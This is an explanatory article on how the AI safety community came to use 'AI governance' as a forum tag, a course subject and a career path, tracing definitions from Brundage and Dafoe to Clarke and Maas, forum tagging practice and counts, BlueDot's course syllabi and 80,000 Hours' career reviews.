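# "AI governance" as a forum tag, a course subject and a career path in the AI safety community

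## What does "AI governance" mean in this community, and where did the label come from?

In the AI safety community, "AI governance" means the study and shaping of norms, policies and institutions for the arrival of advanced AI. The community is a loose group of researchers, funders, students and officials who think advanced AI could do humanity enormous harm and want to prevent it. Much of its money and staff comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Members of the AI safety community usually treat governance as a counterpart to technical AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems themselves safe. Technical researchers try, for example, to get a system to do what its designers intend (alignment), to understand what goes on inside it (interpretability), or to keep it in check even if it misbehaves (control).

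Much of the discussion takes place on three websites. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a forum about reasoning that became one of the main places to argue about AI risk. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, so it covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI. The LessWrong team runs the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical alignment research whose posts also appear on LessWrong. Two organisations matter for careers. 80,000 Hours advises people on using their careers to work on the world's most pressing problems, and BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety and AI governance.

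People in these circles also rely heavily on the term "neglectedness", meaning how few people or resources are already devoted to a problem. They use it as a sign of how much one more person or resource would add, since the tenth researcher on a question probably has more left to find than the thousandth.

### From "policy and strategy" to "governance"

Before it was called "AI governance", the work went by names such as "AI policy" and "AI strategy". In June 2017 80,000 Hours published Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". He chose "societal" over "governmental" because companies and others also make policy in this broad sense. "AI strategy" meant the big-picture questions, such as whether a few actors or many should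 hold powerful AI.

Brundage also divided the subject by time. Short-term policy covered liability for driverless cars, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance. Long-term policy covered issues that would arise only with far more capable systems, or become much more acute with them. He conceded that the line was "not very solid", but he guessed that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems, and so called that part significantly more neglected. He put four sorts of job under the same heading: research, posts in government and industry, advocacy, and recruitment.

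Three months later Carrick Flynn, who did the recruiting at FHI, made "strategy" the main term. His *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) divides the field into AI strategy research, policy implementation, and the operations work that keeps the organisations running. Flynn thought strategy had to come first. He wanted people to hold back from concrete proposals until the strategic situation was clearer, apart from three or perhaps four safe recommendations to governments: fund safety research, commit to the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, fund joint international projects. Jade Leung, who read a draft, pointed out that the scheme had no place for the research that turns a strategy into a workable policy.

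Flynn defined AI strategy research as the study of how people should handle the transition to advanced AI, in its "political, economic, military, governance, and ethical dimensions". A year later, Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) described the field in terms of the same transition and the same five dimensions, but called it AI governance. Flynn had credited his wording to Luke Muehlhauser and to Dafoe, a political scientist at FHI, so Dafoe was relabeling a shared definition rather than borrowing Flynn's.

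An endnote to Flynn's post quotes an earlier scheme from a draft by Dafoe, in which the whole field is called "AI strategy" and governance is one of its four parts, alongside the technical landscape, AI politics and AI policy. The abstract of Dafoe's Stanford talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, seems to show an intermediate version with three parts, the last of which is "AI governance". By August 2018, "AI governance" was the name of the whole field. The part Dafoe had called governance became "AI ideal governance", and drafting actual policies was no longer a separate part.

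The reason was probably institutional, though this is a guess from the timing. While the agenda was still in preparation, Dafoe said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that almost a dozen people at FHI had come together as the Center for the Governance of AI, now usually called GovAI. The group would have had reason to want the field's name to match its own.

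### Dafoe's map and his theory of impact

Dafoe defined safety research as the study of how to build AI, and governance as the study of the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. He explained the three parts of governance by comparing the field to planning a new city. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI will be able to do, when, and how much it will cost to make it safe, much as a planner might study the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers the firms, governments and publics whose rivalry could hurt them all, as a planner must deal with developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance is the master plan. Governance and safety overlap, since AI safety has its own chapter within the technical landscape. But only one of the four catastrophes Dafoe lists, superhuman systems with the wrong values, is a safety problem in the engineer's sense.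 The other three are lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, and the slow loss of human values under competition, and they are a large part of the case for having a second field.

Dafoe made a broader case for AI governance in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), an EA Forum post. Many people had come to the subject by imagining a single superintelligent agent. Dafoe asked them also to imagine an ecology of many AI systems, and AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. In those scenarios, much of the danger is "structural", meaning that nobody intends the harm and no single engineer could have prevented it. His example is the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change. The field therefore needs economists, lawyers and experts on nuclear deterrence, and Dafoe wanted it to grow as a "Metropolis" with dense links to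 other disciplines.

The same post argues that research matters by producing assets that later help somebody (a chief executive, a general, a diplomat) to decide well. In what Dafoe calls the product model, the asset is a written answer to a specific question, just as the product of vaccine research is a vaccine. He thought this model missed most of the value of AI governance research. He estimated that about 80% of that value lies in the competence researchers gain, their standing and connections, and the junior people whom the work trains and places. For technical safety research, he thought the written product accounted for a larger share of the value, but still less than half. To support his view, he cited the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to bring nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells had foreseen atomic bombs in 1913 and so helped the physicist Leo Szilard to see an arms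 race coming, but the outcome depended on bargains, personalities and technical details that no earlier blueprint could have covered. Dafoe thought it would have helped to have informed people whom those in power trusted.

The nuclear case supports the general point better than it supports the number, which is Dafoe's own judgement and not a measurement. He also ran a research centre, and the argument strengthens its case for donations. Outsiders can hardly check a benefit that consists of people's knowledge and contacts. Dafoe did qualify the argument by saying that the written product matters more as problems become concrete and urgent, as when someone has to draft the constitution of a new institution.

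### Narrower names

None of this settled whose work counted as AI governance. Muehlhauser led grantmaking in the area at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he defined the term so broadly that it includes nearly everyone: the norms, laws, politics and institutions, "not just governments", that will affect what AI does to society. He called the part he cared about "longtermist AI governance", a phrase he believed Dafoe had coined. This covers research, practice, advocacy and the training of talent, provided that the motive is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now.

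Defining AI governance by motive is awkward because many people funded to work on it may not share the motive. Muehlhauser wrote that the vast majority of his governance grants supported people who, as far as he knew, had no sympathy with longtermism and might never have heard of it. People who did share the motive still disagreed. After hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of the field, he found very little consensus even on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of catastrophe.

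In January 2022 Sam Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape* adopted Open Philanthropy's definition with one change. For Clarke, governance was the activity of bringing such norms and institutions about. He guessed that around 60 people did this out of concern for the very long term, and he arranged their work along a line:

- strategy research, which looks for goals worth pursuing;
- tactics research, which looks for plans to reach them;
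- policy development, which turns a plan into a specific request to a government or company;
- advocacy for that request;
- implementation, by civil servants or company staff.

Clarke's scheme puts field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people so that the field grows, outside the line. The scheme fills the gap that Leung had noticed. It also makes strategy a part of governance, whereas Dafoe's early draft had made governance a part of strategy.

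A reader objected that many of Clarke's examples came from people with other motives. Very few staff at CSET, a Washington think tank on Clarke's list, worked from a longtermist point of view, for instance, while most or all staff at FHI did. Clarke agreed. The distinction matters for his figure of 60, which counts only people with longtermist motives, not everyone whose work the community found useful. The word "longtermist" soon became optional in the label. *A summary of current work in AI governance* (2023) used Clarke's scheme to describe "AI governance" in general.

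Matthijs Maas instead changed the qualifier. In *Components of strategic clarity* (2022), he wrote of a "Long-term AI Governance" community; by the following year he was using "advanced AI governance", which refers to the technology and leaves out the motive. His 2023 literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, *Advanced AI governance*, sorts the field into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could do what about it, and work that recommends policies. His criterion for inclusion is broad and a little circular. Research belongs if it "helps answer a part of the advanced AI governance puzzle", whatever its author's politics or vocabulary, so the review has room for histories of how states have governed quite different technologies.

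"Advanced" is also imprecise. In his agenda, Dafoe explained it as substantially more capable than the systems of 2018, and he repeated the note in a 2020 post with the year changed. Every leading model now in use meets the original definition. Maas's definition avoids this problem by covering "existing and future AI systems", but it doesn't distinguish this field from other people's work on AI policy.

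### Two other meanings

Outside the community, "AI governance" probably most often means what a company does to keep its own use of AI lawful and in line with its aims. The IAPP, a professional association that began with privacy officers, offers training and certification in it. In the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, produced with the company Credo AI, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, as were over 85% of those that already used AI. Privacy, legal, security and IT departments do much of this work. It is a different occupation from that of Clarke's 60 people, despite the shared name, and BlueDot Impact states that its course is not about compliance.

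AI ethics is harder to separate from AI governance because the two fields share some of their subject matter. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the power of large technology companies. Dafoe lists several of these as concerns too. In 2022 a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk posted an introductory talk on the EA Forum that used "AI governance" to cover both fields. His examples of people working on it included Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of large language models, as well as competition regulators and the US director of national intelligence.

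A reader replied that it made no sense to put two groups with such opposed priorities and ways of thinking under one label. The reader also warned that if people from the safety side backed rules on today's narrow systems purely to slow AI down, and not for the reasons ethics researchers give, they could provoke a serious backlash. The speaker answered that there need not be much conflict, since both groups want safe, beneficial and responsible AI, and pointed to three papers on bridging near-term and long-term concerns. Another reader agreed with the speaker and saw a single overarching problem.

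Both can be right, because they rely on different definitions. Someone who documents bias in hiring software works on AI governance under Open Philanthropy's broad wording, but under "longtermist AI governance" only if the far future is their reason for doing it. The reader's worry about tactics applies under either definition, because it concerns trust between the groups. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has written papers with ethicists, later argued on the same forum for a core of cooperative work on the problems that benefit from it. He granted that some ethics researchers are hostile to EA, but thought AI ethics was at least as divided as EA. Someone who wished to share his optimism doubted there would be much progress unless AI advanced far enough to make the extreme risks more salient.

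## What do the forum tags collect, and how are they arranged?

On the forums, readers decide by vote whether each post counts as AI governance. LessWrong, the EA Forum and the Alignment Forum each have a tag with that name. A tag is a label attached to posts, and its page shows a definition at the top with the labelled posts underneath. The EA Forum calls its tags "topics".

### How a tag works

According to LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ* (2020), any user can apply a tag to any post, which counts as a vote that the tag is relevant. Other users can vote the relevance up or down, and the post keeps the tag as long as the total stays above zero. Votes from users with more karma (points earned when others upvote their writing) count for more. If a user whose vote counts for two adds "AI Governance" to a post about chip factories, two readers with one vote each can remove the tag by voting against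 it. The LessWrong team can also overrule the vote, for instance when it splits one tag into two.

The relevance score also sets the default order of posts on the tag's page. In an early guide, LessWrong's *Site Meta Quick Guide to Tagging*, the team asked users to vote a post up if the tag really applies to it or if it is one of the best posts on the subject, so the score mixes relevance with quality. The score is separate from a post's karma, so a post with low karma can rank above one with a much higher total. In an April 2025 copy of LessWrong's *AI Governance* page, the first entry is a reading list with 24 points and the second is a post with 679.

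Anyone can create a tag or edit a tag's definition, though the team has the final say on both. According to the FAQ, many people apply tags without reading the definition, so a tag can "drift" from its intended use. The team therefore advises choosing self-explanatory names. "AI governance" is not ideal by that standard because it has several meanings.

The EA Forum has a similar system, in which votes move a post up or down a topic's list. The two sites differ more in what they ask taggers to include. The EA Forum's draft guidelines require a "substantive" discussion of the topic, roughly a paragraph or five sentences at minimum, which can be in the comments. LessWrong's tags are meant to be closer to curated reading lists, and its FAQ advises against tagging posts that are poor or that mention the subject only in passing. So a post could reasonably have the tag on one site and not on the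 other.

The AI governance tag on the Alignment Forum is almost certainly the same entry as LessWrong's, shown on both sites. The two definitions are identical word for word, and the Alignment Forum's help page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), says that the site shares its code and database with LessWrong. The help page refers readers who want posts on a sub-topic to the AI section of the "Concepts" page, the index of tags.

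### Two definitions

LessWrong defines AI governance as the question of how to ensure that "society benefits at large from increasingly powerful AI systems". According to the site, solving technical alignment is necessary for this but "by no means sufficient", and governance also includes policy, economics, sociology, law and many other fields.

The EA Forum's entry on AI governance defines it as the study of the norms, policies and institutions that can help humanity through the transition to a world with advanced AI. Its examples range from global coordination on regulating AI development to incentives for companies to be more careful in their research. The wording is close to Dafoe's, and the short list of further reading includes his 2020 post, Brundage's guide and Muehlhauser's essay. A note on careers cites 80,000 Hours' choice of this work as a "priority path". The forum's entry on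 AI safety has a similar note, so the advice reflects the interests of the site's readers more than anything specific to governance.

Under LessWrong's definition, governance would still have much to do even if alignment were solved, since a system that does what its owner wants may still benefit only the owner. Taken literally, the EA Forum's definition excludes people who lobby for, draft or enforce laws, because that work is not study. Brundage and Clarke both counted such people as part of the field. Neither forum's definition mentions motive or catastrophe, so both could include AI ethics.

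Both texts have changed little, even though the subject has changed a great deal. According to a mirror of the EA Forum, the forum's entry was last edited in July 2022, and the text was still in place in November 2026. Everything on the reading list dates from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released. LessWrong's page was edited in February 2025 and had the same definition in October 2026. The posts are a better guide to what the community now means by the label.

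### What people file under it

One of the older popular posts on LessWrong's page, with 165 points, is Richard Ngo's *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* (2018), about whether to do AI policy work or something else. Since 2023 much of the page has been about events in government: the Biden administration's executive order on AI, the international summits, and SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. At least ten posts in the April 2025 copy have the bill's number in their titles. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote several of them, including *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), a 53-minute read by the site's estimate.

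Other posts are about trying to influence governments and companies directly. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023) had 307 points, and Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) had 221. Responsible scaling policies are companies' promises to add safeguards, or stop, if their models develop certain dangerous abilities.

The best-known arguments for slowing down scored even higher. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) had 556 points on the page for a narrower tag, LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*. Posts that raised doubts also scored well. On the same page, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), by the user 1a3orn, had 235 points. A lawyer's objection to defining a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its outcome, which Katalina Hernandez posted in September 2025, had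 253. Being listed on the page doesn't mean a post was popular, since a January 2026 proposal for continuous supervision of AI companies had only 8 points.

The EA Forum's collection has more posts about jobs. Four of the first sixteen posts on the mirror of its *AI governance* page are career guides or course announcements, including one guide for Singapore and another for Europeans, compared with none of the first sixteen on LessWrong's page. Dafoe's essay on the theory of impact comes first on the EA Forum, with 262 points. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), about Szilard and the nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, had 489 points but is more than fifty places lower. Voters presumably gave it a lower relevance score because they saw it as a history of nuclear weapons with a lesson for AI governance, which is a fair use of the score.

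The EA Forum's page also includes open campaigning, although its definition uses the word "study". In May 2025 Holly Elmore, who leads the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, asked Americans to call their senators and oppose a federal override of state AI laws. Her post had 168 points. The page includes business news as well, such as a link to a *Financial Times* story about Google's investment in Anthropic.

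Some posts seem to be tagged by mistake. The EA Forum's page has one on how language models handle graph theory problems, and LessWrong's has a prediction about the architecture of future AI systems. A few stray entries make little difference to someone browsing, but they mean a tag's count can include posts it shouldn't, as well as miss posts it should include.

### Narrower and neighbouring tags

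LessWrong has a handful of broad "core" tags, one of which is AI, and the team's description of that tag explicitly includes strategy and governance. Below that level there is no strict tree. Mowshowitz's guide to SB 1047 carries both AI Governance and Regulation and AI Risk, and there is also a separate tag for the bill itself. In August 2026 the index at LessWrong gave these totals:

| Tag | Posts |
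|---|---|
| AI | 20,017 |
| Interpretability | 1,493 |
| AI Governance | 1,132 |
| AI Control | 771 |
| Regulation and AI Risk | 179 |
| Slowing Down AI | 65 |
| AI Development Pause | 49 |
| Compute Governance | 31 |
| Responsible Scaling Policies | 30 |

Compute governance means rules about the chips and data centres that AI developers need. The five narrower policy tags at the bottom of the table add up to 354 posts. Even if those were 354 different posts, all also tagged AI Governance, 778 of the 1,132 AI Governance posts would have none of the five. So the narrower tags cover a few topics that somebody chose to label, rather than dividing up the whole subject.

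Some tags nearly duplicate each other. Slowing Down AI, AI Development Pause and a tag for PauseAI (8 posts) are hard to distinguish, as are AI arms race (17) and AI Racing (10). A reader looking for everything on pausing AI would have to check several tag pages and also search.

The Regulation and AI Risk tag has a much longer definition than AI Governance. It is a short literature review, with sources from 1997 to 2015, on whether governments could regulate AGI at all. McGinnis (2010) argues that governments should fund safe projects instead of regulating, partly because AGI research could be done in a garage, whereas nuclear weapons need a large infrastructure. Kaushal and Nolan (2015) add that anyone willing to evade the rules could move faster than those who followed them. But Scherer (2015) thinks regulation could work because governments and large corporations are increasingly prominent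 in AI research. Scherer's premise has proved more accurate, since training a leading model now takes an enormous data centre. The posts under the tag include a detailed reading of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, a kind of rule that the review's sources could discuss only in theory.

The EA Forum links its topics through lists of related entries. For AI governance, the list includes compute governance, global governance, antitrust law, and standards and regulation. Antitrust law is there because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking it. The list also includes topics further from policy, such as AI forecasting, the economics and ethics of AI, and the "alignment tax" (the extra cost of building an aligned system).

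These links don't always run both ways. The entries for AI safety and for public communication on AI safety list AI governance as related, but the AI governance entry lists neither. Under the forum's guidelines, users shouldn't add a broader tag automatically. A post on compute governance, for example, should get the AI governance tag only if it is relevant enough to AI governance in its own right. A broader tag can therefore have fewer posts than its sub-topics have together.

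The tags are untidy partly because a single page serves as both an encyclopedia article and a filing label. In an EA Forum discussion about how to divide the AI entries, one participant pointed out that somebody might well want separate labels for safety, risks and alignment, but that this was a bad reason to write three articles that repeat one another.

### How much of LessWrong is about governance?

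The share of LessWrong's AI writing that deals with governance is probably a good deal higher than the 5.7% found by dividing 1,132 by 20,017. In April 2025, after a post complained that the site barely addressed governance and outreach, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, sorted a list of submissions with the AI tag by hand. He judged 34% to be clearly about governance or relevant to it, and another 12% to be possible cases.

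The list probably had about 33 posts, because another user who went over the same titles accepted four, thought a fifth possible, and put the share at 12 to 15%. The complaint itself was on the list, so the posts were recent, probably from no more than a few days. Even if those days were typical, the sample is so small that chance alone could easily move Habryka's 34% by 16 percentage points in either direction.

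The two counts differ mainly because Habryka included anything relevant to AI policy, even if it was not directly about policy. For example, the other user had marked an item by Mowshowitz only as a "maybe", but Habryka argued that Mowshowitz's analysis almost always includes a lot of policy discussion. Both readings are defensible, and the broader one more than doubles the count.

The 5.7% figure covers the whole archive, including years when few people on the site wrote about policy, and it depends on somebody having added the tag. In *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)* (2023), the LessWrong team explained that moderators and a language model make sure almost every post has at least one core tag, such as AI. For most other tags, nobody had reliably labelled the older posts, and the team could not distinguish posts that someone had decided not to tag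 from posts that nobody had checked. The total for AI is therefore nearly complete, but the total for AI Governance has gaps, which lowers the percentage. The team said it might extend the automatic tagging to more subjects. If it has since done so for governance, recent posts will be better covered than old ones.

The tag may miss most of LessWrong's governance posts. If the stricter count of 12% held for the whole archive, the site would have about 2,400 governance posts, and fewer than half of them would carry the tag. At Habryka's 34%, there would be about 6,800, and one in six would carry it. Both totals are probably too high, because governance was a smaller subject on the site before 2023.

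Other tags have gaps too. The AI Alignment tag has only eight posts, although alignment is one of the site's main subjects, presumably because people use the core tag or something more specific. Users may have applied one tag more thoroughly than another, so the table doesn't reliably show that LessWrong has a third more writing on interpretability than on governance. Habryka's impression was that governance and outreach might be tied for the most popular category on the site, or a little behind technical alignment.

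## How did courses and career guides turn the label into a line of work?

LessWrong's tag page lists more than a thousand posts on AI governance, and newcomers have to work out for themselves which to read first and what jobs the reading might lead to. From 2021, people in the same community ran courses that put some of the reading in order, and 80,000 Hours repeatedly rewrote its guide to the jobs.

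### From one week to a whole course

In 2021 EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group, ran an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost all mental work at least as well as people. Dewi Erwan managed the course and Richard Ngo designed its curriculum. By October its latest cohort had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. The course had seven main weeks of reading. The first week introduced AGI and forecasts of when it might arrive. The next five covered how AI systems might acquire the wrong goals and how researchers might prevent it, and only the last covered AI governance.

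That week's four readings took about two hours. They were Dafoe's essay on the field's theory of impact, a piece by Jesse Clifton on failures of cooperation, Muehlhauser's account of his governance grants, and part of a paper by Nick Bostrom that treats invention as a random draw that may one day produce a catastrophic technology. None of them introduces a particular law or regulator, so students came away with reasons to care about governance but little idea of how to do it.

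A separate governance programme followed in November. In the announcement, *AI Governance Course* (2021), the organisers said there was "no scalable introduction to the field" with enough breadth, depth and information about careers. They offered eight weeks of reading and group discussion, talks, and a four-week capstone project. The programme took two to four hours a week and lasted 11 weeks, so the project presumably overlapped with the reading. When someone asked about the next round, the reply was that they might do better to start reading immediately, because an extra six months could matter a lot to someone considering a career change.

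Members of the organising team later founded BlueDot Impact, which took over the course. BlueDot Impact (2023) announced a free 12-week version for July to September of that year. It again had eight weeks of reading and a four-week project, but now took about five hours a week. BlueDot had just renamed the course website from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals. It thought the course would most help people with policy experience, people with technical backgrounds, and students or others early in their careers, but it expected at least a quarter of participants to fit none of these descriptions. It warned that it would probably have to reject some applicants.

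A copy of that summer's syllabus is on a personal website under the title *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*. Its time estimates for the core reading add up to about eleven and a half hours. More than a third of that time was for reading on how machine learning works and why advanced AI might be dangerous, and about half was for policy. The policy weeks roughly followed a single plan, in which governments would set safety standards for AI developers, then keep advanced chips and know-how from those who might evade the standards, and then make international agreements that they could verify by monitoring computing power. The course then spent a week on other proposals, including Grace's essay on slowing down AI and Dafoe's 2018 agenda, and a week on career advice.

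BlueDot wrote about a quarter of the forty core readings itself, including primers on safety standards and AI chips, presumably because nobody else had written suitable introductions.

In early 2025 BlueDot condensed the material into a five-day course. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* took about 15 hours and ran six times in January and February. It cost BlueDot roughly £600 per participant, but payment was optional. The course was for policy professionals who suddenly had to answer questions about AI, technical people changing fields, and students who had already studied some form of governance. BlueDot advised people to look elsewhere if they didn't know how a bill becomes law, or if they wanted to learn how AI works and why it might be dangerous. It had a separate introductory course on those AI topics. The longer curriculum, BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course*, still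 covered risks, standards and regulation, and foreign policy when BlueDot last updated it in April 2025.

### What the 2026 course teaches

BlueDot Impact's current course, now called *Frontier AI Governance*, is longer than its predecessor. It takes about 40 hours, in six units that participants complete in either six days or six weeks. "Frontier AI" means the most capable current models. Each unit has four to five hours of reading and exercises, followed by a two-hour discussion led by someone who works in AI governance. The course is free and requires no technical qualification. Many of its examples are American, with others from Britain, the EU and China. BlueDot says it is "not a course on corporate compliance or internal AI-use policies".

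The online page for the last unit, BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, outlines all six units. The table lists them beside the weeks of the 2023 syllabus. Each column is in teaching order, and entries in the same row don't necessarily correspond.

| | 2023 weeks | 2026 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to machine learning | State of play at the frontier |
| 2 | Potential catastrophic risks from AI | Power, windows, and dependencies |
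| 3 | Challenges in achieving AI safety | The proposal landscape |
| 4 | AI standards and regulations | Race conditions, power concentration and governance in the limit |
| 5 | Closing regulatory gaps through non-proliferation | Contested questions in AI governance |
| 6 | Closing regulatory gaps through international agreements | Finding your leverage point |
| 7 | Additional proposals | |
| 8 | Career advice | |

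BlueDot's governance course no longer includes the three introductory weeks it had in 2023. BlueDot now makes the general case for worrying about AI in another course, AGI Strategy, and expects governance students to start with some idea of AI's abilities and risks. In the first unit, they learn to assess claims about current models. They study system cards (developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety tests) and the work of METR and Epoch AI, two organisations that track what AI can do.

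The fourth unit is the largest addition. Participants spend nearly five hours on a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and on what governance could still achieve if events moved that fast. The unit also covers the danger that a few people or organisations could gain too much power. The 2023 syllabus had no week on either subject.

Slowing AI down has become more prominent. In 2023 it was the subject of one essay in the week of additional proposals, but in 2026 participants debate who, if anyone, should slow frontier development, and when. They also debate "open weights", or letting anyone download a model. International agreements have become less prominent. They had their own week in 2023 but are now one of five contested questions, in a section that BlueDot still marks as unfinished. Unit titles no longer mention chips or non-proliferation, though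 both may well come up among the proposals.

The teaching style has also changed. The 2023 course led students through one broad plan, while the 2026 course has them compare several "visions of victory" and then debate the matter with themselves. This seems to suit the field better, since Muehlhauser found that veterans disagreed even about whether faster or slower progress was safer.

### What happens to the students?

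BlueDot's counts of people trained have grown quickly, and they don't quite agree. In early 2025, the five-day course's page listed "2000+" alumni across all the AI Safety Fundamentals courses. An undated summary on BlueDot Impact's website lists over 5,000 professionals trained since 2022 and $35 million raised. The current page for BlueDot Impact's introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, lists both "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained. The undated summary is probably older than this page, since it lists the governance course as 25 hours rather than 40. BlueDot may also have counted only professionals in one place and everyone in another. None of these totals is for the governance course alone, and the later ones appear to include subjects as distant as biosecurity.

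BlueDot names 25 places where its alumni work, including OpenAI, the European Commission and NATO, but doesn't say how many work at each. It gives the same list for the governance course and for AGI Strategy, so the list doesn't show where governance students in particular ended up.

It also can't show that the course got anybody a job. BlueDot recruits people who already work in policy, law or engineering, and some of them may have joined these organisations before they enrolled. Others were looking for such work and might have found it anyway. A fair test would compare participants with similar applicants whom BlueDot turned away for lack of room. BlueDot gives no such comparison with its figures, so they measure how many people the course reached but not how many got jobs because of it.

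### From a profile to a family of career reviews

80,000 Hours had recommended work on AI policy since Brundage's 2017 guide. In November 2021 its profile of the path, which also appeared on the EA Forum, was titled *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*. The work aimed to share the benefits of powerful AI widely, avoid inflaming military competition, and get the groups developing AI to cooperate on safety. Suggested employers included the White House science office, the National Security Council, the US military's research agencies and Chinese think tanks.

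80,000 Hours described steep entry requirements. For government jobs, it wanted people who could maintain many relationships and tolerate slow bureaucracy, and who were ideally US citizens. Researchers typically had to be able to get into a top-ten graduate school in a relevant subject. Until recently, it added, a researcher had also needed to become one of the top 30 or so people in the field fairly quickly, whereas government posts could absorb hundreds of people. It expected candidates for either path to be convinced already that long-term AI safety was important.

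80,000 Hours also warned that it was easy to make things worse by accident. It cited the "unilateralist's curse": if many well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it. So it advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning and meeting people rather than pushing for a specific proposal. Flynn had asked for similar restraint in 2017.

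By 2023 the label had changed to "AI governance and coordination", and 80,000 Hours published a far longer review under that name. It divided the work into six categories:

- government;
- research on policy and strategy;
- jobs inside AI companies;
- advocacy and lobbying;
- third-party auditing and evaluation;
- international work.

Two of these, advocacy and auditing, hardly existed as occupations yet, so the review partly described jobs that its writers hoped would appear. 80,000 Hours knew of few openings in advocacy, because there was no large public movement to regulate AI. Its main example in auditing was one nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release.

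The advice on fit was correspondingly loose. 80,000 Hours told people early in their careers to build skills, contacts and credentials they could use when an opportunity came, rather than aim for one particular job. It said that social and political skill would be a great asset in most policy roles, and that people with fairly modest technical qualifications could also do well in Washington, where officials often had no one to explain the technology. Lacking US citizenship remained a barrier to many of the most important US posts. People trying independent research were advised to stop after a month or a little longer unless they got funding or very encouraging feedback.

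The list of possible harms was much longer than in 2021. Someone might promote a policy at the expense of a better one, raise tensions between countries by how they talked about AI risk, or set a precedent for a dangerous government to exploit later. They might give the impression that the risks were under control when they weren't, or hold back a technology that would have done great good. Avoiding one of these harms can cause another, since a person who plays down the risks to avoid a panic may give false reassurance. The list alone isn't enough to decide what anyone should do, and 80,000 Hours used it mainly to argue for being humble, consulting others and avoiding steps that are hard to reverse. It also mentioned burnout, because it had seen people it advised take policy jobs and soon leave them.

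80,000 Hours' archive page *Long-term AI policy* shows that the next name, "AI governance and policy", was in use by February 2024. The change seems to have been mostly cosmetic, since the summary of the renamed review, *AI governance and policy* (Fenwick, 2023), kept the warning that people might "accidentally exacerbate the threats rather than mitigate them". 80,000 Hours updated the review again in August 2024. By mid-2026 it had also shortened the archive's label from "Long-term AI policy" to "AI policy", much as others had dropped "longtermist".

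A bigger change came when 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would concentrate on helping the transition to a world with AGI go well, because the risks were large and people had done fairly little to reduce them. It kept its older material on other problems online, but now thought that most of the very best ways to have an impact with one's career involved AGI. Its chief executive by then was Niel Bowerman, who had written its 2019 guide to working in US AI policy.

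### The 2026 reviews

During 2026, several reviews, each covering a narrower kind of work, replaced the single one. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* is for people with quantitative backgrounds, who might work for auditors, think tanks, AI companies or government agencies. Its main example is the October 2022 US restriction on exports of chips above a certain level of performance. Within months, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one specification altered to put it just under the limit. Somebody who understood chips might have written a rule that was harder to get around. 80,000 Hours thinks that such people are scarce, and that many roles require less expertise than candidates assume, provided they can explain technical matters to people without technical training. The drawbacks it lists are lower pay than in industry, less job security, and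 more writing and talking than the name suggests.

80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* covers work in the White House, federal agencies, Congress and the states. The work suits people who build trust easily and can tolerate Washington's networking culture, where a newcomer may need 20 or 30 introductory conversations to break into one professional circle. Many of the jobs are partisan, and even a past donation can tie somebody to one party. 80,000 Hours now argues that carrying out a policy is often harder than thinking of a good one. In 2023 it presented joining the government at a low level and working up as the standard route. It now generally advises against starting in a junior civil service job, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time, possibly too long if AI advances as fast as 80,000 Hours expects.

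The bar for researchers has dropped since 2021. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* lists research experience as the most important qualification, and this can come from a job, a degree or an independent project. It uses CSET as its model. Researchers there began studying export controls in 2019, when few policymakers cared about AI, and later testified to Congress about them. But 80,000 Hours repeats a warning from 2023 that much research on AI governance may prove useless. Even when a policy passes, it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of research made a difference, or whether the policy was good. The same doubt applies to the CSET example, which is evidence that officials listened to the researchers but doesn't show that they were right to listen.

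Now that the work is divided up, the warnings about harm are uneven. 80,000 Hours rates the risk of doing accidental harm as higher in the US government than in most other governance work, since a bad law is much harder to undo than a misguided report. It particularly worries that people could tie AI safety to one political camp. For researchers, the main danger is wasted effort, although those at AI companies may also help make AI more powerful. The review of technical governance covers harm the least and refers readers to a separate article on jobs at AI companies. Yet a badly designed safety test could easily produce the false reassurance that 80,000 Hours warned everybody about in 2023.

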